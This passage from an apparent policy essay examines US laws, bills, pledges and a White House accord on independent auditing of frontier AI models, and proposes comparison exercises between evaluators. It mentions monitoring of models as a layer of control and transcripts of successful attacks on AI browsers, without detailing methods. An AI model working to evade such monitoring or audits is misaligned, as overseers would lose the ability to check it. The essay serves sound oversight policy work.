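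Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an expensive assurance process would shut out smaller developers. The main barrier is engineers' time rather than computing. On the protocol's estimates, the first round would cost each lab about $7,200 per model, but a start-up may not be able to spare two people for 60 days. It could still join the exercise in which all the labs score the same transcripts.

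Secrecy about the rules can exclude small companies too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, August 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. An event's specification should be public apart from the unseen tasks, and any organisation that can run it should be able to enter.

Foreign labs are harder to include. The best open-weight models come from China, and others have already learned from Moonshot's published checks how hosts can distort a model. But few governments would let a foreign company read transcripts of successful attacks on browsers. The organiser can open the harmless tests to anyone and let the government partner decide who sees the dangerous ones. Chinese labs would then miss the part that matters most for safety claims, which is a serious limitation, but the harmless tests would still be worth running.

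### What laws and pledges require

US lawmakers and companies have taken several steps towards outside checks on AI. Most of the laws and bills concern independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria.

| Measure | Status | Main provision | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Verifiers can obtain state designation; developers need not hire one | Approved 9 September 2026; designation by 2028 |
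| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large developers must have annual independent audits | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Licensed verifiers would assess very large developers every six months | Introduced July 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators get access similar to employees' | September 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement by six companies | Hire an outside auditor and set minimum internal standards for controls | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

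California's SB 813, which the governor has approved (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires a verifier to demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to the state's Government Operations Agency. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Neither law creates demand for verification, because developers can ignore the designated organisations.

Illinois does create demand. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes SB 315 as the first US law to require large developers to have annual independent compliance audits. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require, so an auditor could confirm that a lab ran its hacking evaluation but miss a faulty scorer.

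The FRONTIER AI Act would go further by having the Department of Commerce license the verifiers. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US member of the international network of institutes, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. A separate discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would encourage verifiers to report bad news, but it would also weaken the deterrent against careless work.

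The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies set a deadline of the end of the year for hiring the auditors, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

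Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the companies and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Avani Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. The January deadline has a similar weakness because the standards are internal, so six companies could each meet it with different standards.

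None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues describe for these laws and bills requires evaluators to show that their results agree, and neither do the accord's four commitments or the pledges on embedded evaluators. Under California's requirement of documented methods, for example, two verifiers could document their methods thoroughly, both receive the state's designation, and then score the same model at 30% and 50%.

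Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that numbers are hard to compare across firms when each invents its own test. Kalkar and colleagues come closest to a remedy, though theirs is still a proposal. They want evaluators to take proficiency tests, some hidden in routine work, and would reserve part of the common fund for repeating evaluations. Like the comparisons that accredited laboratories must join, these measures would test the evaluators as well as the models.

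Existing measures would allow a trial before any new law passes. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could begin by having all six companies and their new auditors score the same set of harmless transcripts. California could count participation in a comparison as evidence of a verifier's expertise. If Congress passes the FRONTIER AI Act, CAISI could include comparisons in its evaluation standards. Audits in Illinois don't start until 2028, which leaves time for two or three events first.

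However, a law shouldn't require evaluators' results to agree. Evaluators that risked losing their licence for an unusual score would adjust their scores towards everyone else's, and the one that had found a real danger would have the most to lose by reporting it. If the law instead required them to take part, share their logs and explain any gaps between their scores, an evaluator with good evidence could keep its score.
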